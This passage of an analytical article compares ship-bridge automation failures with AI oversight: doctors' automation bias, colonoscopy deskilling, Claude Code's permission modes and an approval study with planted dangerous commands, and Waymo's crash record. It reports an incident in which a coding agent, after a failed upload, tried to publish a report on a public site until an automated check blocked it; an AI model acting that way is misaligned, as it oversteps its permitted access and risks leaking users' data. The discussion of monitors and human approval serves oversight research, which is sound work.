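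Experiments like these exaggerate the danger in daily use, because the researchers made the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used a real system's own errors, and the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 32 readings, pathologists lost accuracy after seeing its output, but they gained accuracy in a larger number of readings.

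Doctors also sometimes make the same mistakes as an AI assistant without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first choice matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Counting automation bias from accident reports may overstate it, because an officer who agreed with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone. Medsys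 AI, which makes the assistant, is among the three authors' affiliations.

### Lost inputs, unclear control and old settings

The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to a worse source of position data. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can also switch to a worse option when its first one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate automated check blocked the attempt.

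That is one anecdote from the maker, and there is little systematic evidence. A pilot audit, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), gave false findings to AI agents that interpret medical images. How much the agents deferred to a finding depended on who had supposedly made it. An AI system can therefore turn a bad input into a confident conclusion, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

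Claude Code also has modes, which users can lose track of as a ship's officers do. In manual mode it asks the user to approve actions. In auto mode an automated check reviews them, and in another mode the agent skips approvals. Users can also save rules that let certain commands through without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approvals. The effect of a saved rule can therefore change with the mode during the work. A user who lost track of the mode would be in the position of the officer on the *Manawanui*, who moved his levers without knowing that the autopilot was on. Anthropic does not report how often users make this mistake, so for now this comparison is based only on the software's design.

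The evidence about old settings is much better. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. These users resemble the crew of the *Ovit*, who sailed with an unsuitable safety contour, although the crew inherited that setting and the users chose theirs. The figures don't measure how much harm permissive settings cause.

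### Approving by habit

Officers silence chart alarms because almost none of them matter. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, probably for the same reason. To test whether users would notice a request that did matter, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring.

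Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers did worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The human figure may be too low, because Anthropic was justifying a product change and testers on a dummy project had less to lose than developers protecting their own work. Some of the company's data from real use are consistent with the test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and an AI model graded the sessions.

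The raw counts also show how little a human check adds to the automatic one:

- Automated check alone: 937 of 1,053 blocked
- Testers alone: 143 blocked, only six of which the automated check had let through
- Both together: 937 + 6 = 943 blocked, or 89.6%

Adding a person raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the software missed, or about 16, but they caught six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people tended to miss the same commands as the software. Two checks that fail on the same cases catch little more than one, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers found.

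People seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must come from users who wanted something else, but those users had still read what they were asked to approve.

### Do skills fade?

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they need to take over from automation. The best-known test of this with AI is in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

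Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspicious growths on the screen and was used only on certain dates. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less without it.

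Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the busier doctors may have hurried. The study did not record how long they spent on each inspection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important, and also points to differences between the two groups of patients and a detection rate well below the 35% target for American doctors.

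Another figure in the study adds to the doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Fading skill could explain the lower rate if the software made up for only part of the loss, but so could a heavier workload.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years and found no decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates even improved at examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the system and that none of the doctors were beginners. Beginners are the group to worry about because they may never acquire the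 skill.

The gains from the software are better established. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not.

If the Polish loss and the American gain are both real and apply in the same hospital, patients examined with AI gain 4.2 points and patients examined without it lose 6. The two effects cancel out when 4.2 × (1 − q) = 6 × q, where q is the share of examinations done without AI, which gives q = 41%. A hospital where the software almost always works would come out well ahead even if its doctors were losing skill, but one that used it every other day would come out slightly behind. On a ship, q would be the share of time without a good GPS signal, which was tiny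 until jamming spread.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating. That seems the right weight to give it.

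### Where the comparison is weak

Ship equipment follows fixed rules. The *Ovit*'s chart system would have listed the Varne Bank whenever somebody ran the check, and an inspector could have found the bad settings in an afternoon. A modern AI model generalises from examples, so it can handle situations nobody programmed it for, but it can also fail in ways nobody anticipated. Inspecting its settings reveals much less about what it will do than inspecting a chart system's would.

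AI models can also explain their advice. An assistant that picked out the one warning about Haisborough Sand from the 3,000 on the *Muros*, and explained why it mattered, might have prevented the grounding. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

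The most important difference is that AI can catch some of AI's errors, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had no second system checking its position. Anthropic's automated check is one example. Another comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors in which the researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw a reminder of the chatbot's accuracy on tests and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

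The maritime record is therefore better evidence about the people who use AI than about the AI itself, and it provides little evidence about cases in which the person adds nothing. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials of doctors with AI models and notes that doctors who worked with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. If that holds outside written test cases, keeping a person in charge of every decision may reduce accuracy.

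### Driverless cars

The strongest case for removing the person altogether comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the implied figures are about three and 58.

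An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports this. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Waymo evidence is a count, whereas the evidence for ECDIS is a forecast made before the rule took effect. Waymo's reduction is also far too large for differences in reporting to explain.

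In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Several had entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

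The two facts are compatible because, as analysts caution in Quartz (2026), the safety record comes from city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so it provides little evidence about freeway closures. Human drivers used to handle those closures by reading cones and police signals. In this case, the error moved to whoever decided that the cars were ready for freeways.

Automation that fully replaces the driver within set limits still has several advantages over partial automation. Nobody has to wake up, understand the situation and take over within seconds. The system that detects a hazard also brakes for it, whereas the *Solong* sailed on after its radar detected the tanker 37 minutes before the collision. The company knows how many miles its cars drive, so it can calculate a crash rate, which shipping mostly cannot do for its bridge equipment. When something goes wrong, the company or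 a regulator can withdraw the whole fleet from one kind of road in a day and leave it running on the others.

Waymo's approach depends on clear limits on where its cars operate and a safe way to stop. A car can pull over, but a ship in the Singapore Strait cannot. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no equivalent of Waymo's city boundary. Software that looks for one kind of growth on one kind of scan comes closer to Waymo's position.

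### Who answers for a decision that somebody approved?

Many organisations use AI on the condition that a person approves its decisions. The testers who approved dangerous commands show that this approval can be a weak safeguard, yet the approver is the obvious person to blame. Shipping also tends to blame the person in charge. The IMO's new code makes the master responsible even when ashore, and New Zealand charged three *Manawanui* officers after an inquiry that also found twelve wider factors. Moll wrote in 2021 that responsibilities were becoming blurred, and asked whether seafarers could fulfil those they had been given.

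The threat of blame is meant to give approvers a reason to check, but it is a weak way to make them attentive. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with.

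A fairer test is whether the approver had a real chance to catch the error, which requires the relevant information, enough time and knowledge to judge it, and the freedom to refuse. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis after an hour with the patient had that chance and should be held responsible. A developer approving the fiftieth request of the day mostly did not, and whoever designed the system to ask fifty times bears more of the responsibility. Someone who switches off a safeguard is responsible for that choice, as the *Solong*'s master was.

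People may make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, even with a computer, which is one of Skitka's explanations for automation bias. Before anything goes wrong, an organisation should therefore name one person who answers for the system's limits and settings, and another who answers for each decision. Bensalhia (2025), in *Human watchkeepers under microscope*, cites the view that responsibility becomes harder to assign when people supervise vessels less. Waymo's case suggests the opposite, at least for a single company with its own fleet, because California knew which company to stop.

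### Measures and their costs

| Measure | Casualty finding behind it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system stop, or clearly announce it, when it loses a source | *Royal Majesty*: an estimate looked like a satellite fix | Work halts during outages |
| Check important results against a source or model that is unlikely to share the fault | *Royal Majesty*: most checks used the same receiver | Extra computing, and similar models may share errors |
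| Show which mode is active, and test each handover of control | *Radisson*: the master found out too late that a transfer had failed | An extra step every time |
| Make standing permissions expire | *Ovit*: the safety contour was still at the factory default | More requests for people to click through |
| Ask people to approve plans and rare, dangerous actions only | *Muros*: one real warning among 3,000 | No person reviews the rest, and Anthropic's check missed 11% of dangerous commands |
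| Schedule regular work without AI, and measure it separately | *Crown Princess*: an officer took the wheel and made the turn worse | Poorer results on those days |
| Set limits on where the system may work, and enforce them | An uncrewed survey vessel capsized after managers extended its mission | Lost service, as on Waymo's freeways |

Some of these measures conflict. Expiring permissions create more requests, while the *Muros* finding is a reason to have fewer. A sensible compromise is to let permissions lapse at the start of a new project, when the user is already reading a plan, rather than in the middle of the work.

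If a hospital switched off its colonoscopy AI for one examination in ten to let doctors practise without it, and those examinations lost the 4.2 points that the American hospitals gained, it would miss adenomas in about four more patients in every thousand. Those misses would be a real harm, and researchers have not confirmed the loss of skill that the practice is meant to prevent. Hospitals could reduce the harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations or in simulators, as long as the practice resembles the real work.

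Safeguards that users cannot switch off are harder to introduce at sea than in software. Bensalhia reports a consultant's proposal that the bridge watch alarm should start automatically when a ship leaves port, which would have dealt with the silent alarm on the *Solong*. The consultant expects IMO agreement to take four to ten years. Anthropic announced its new default on 7 August 2026 and began applying it a week later. A company that can move this quickly can correct a bad setting for everyone at once, but it can also give millions of people a new bad setting based on its own tests.

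Outsiders could judge such changes better if companies published how much people use their systems as well as what goes wrong, though the companies would lose some commercial secrecy. With driverless cars, for example, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.
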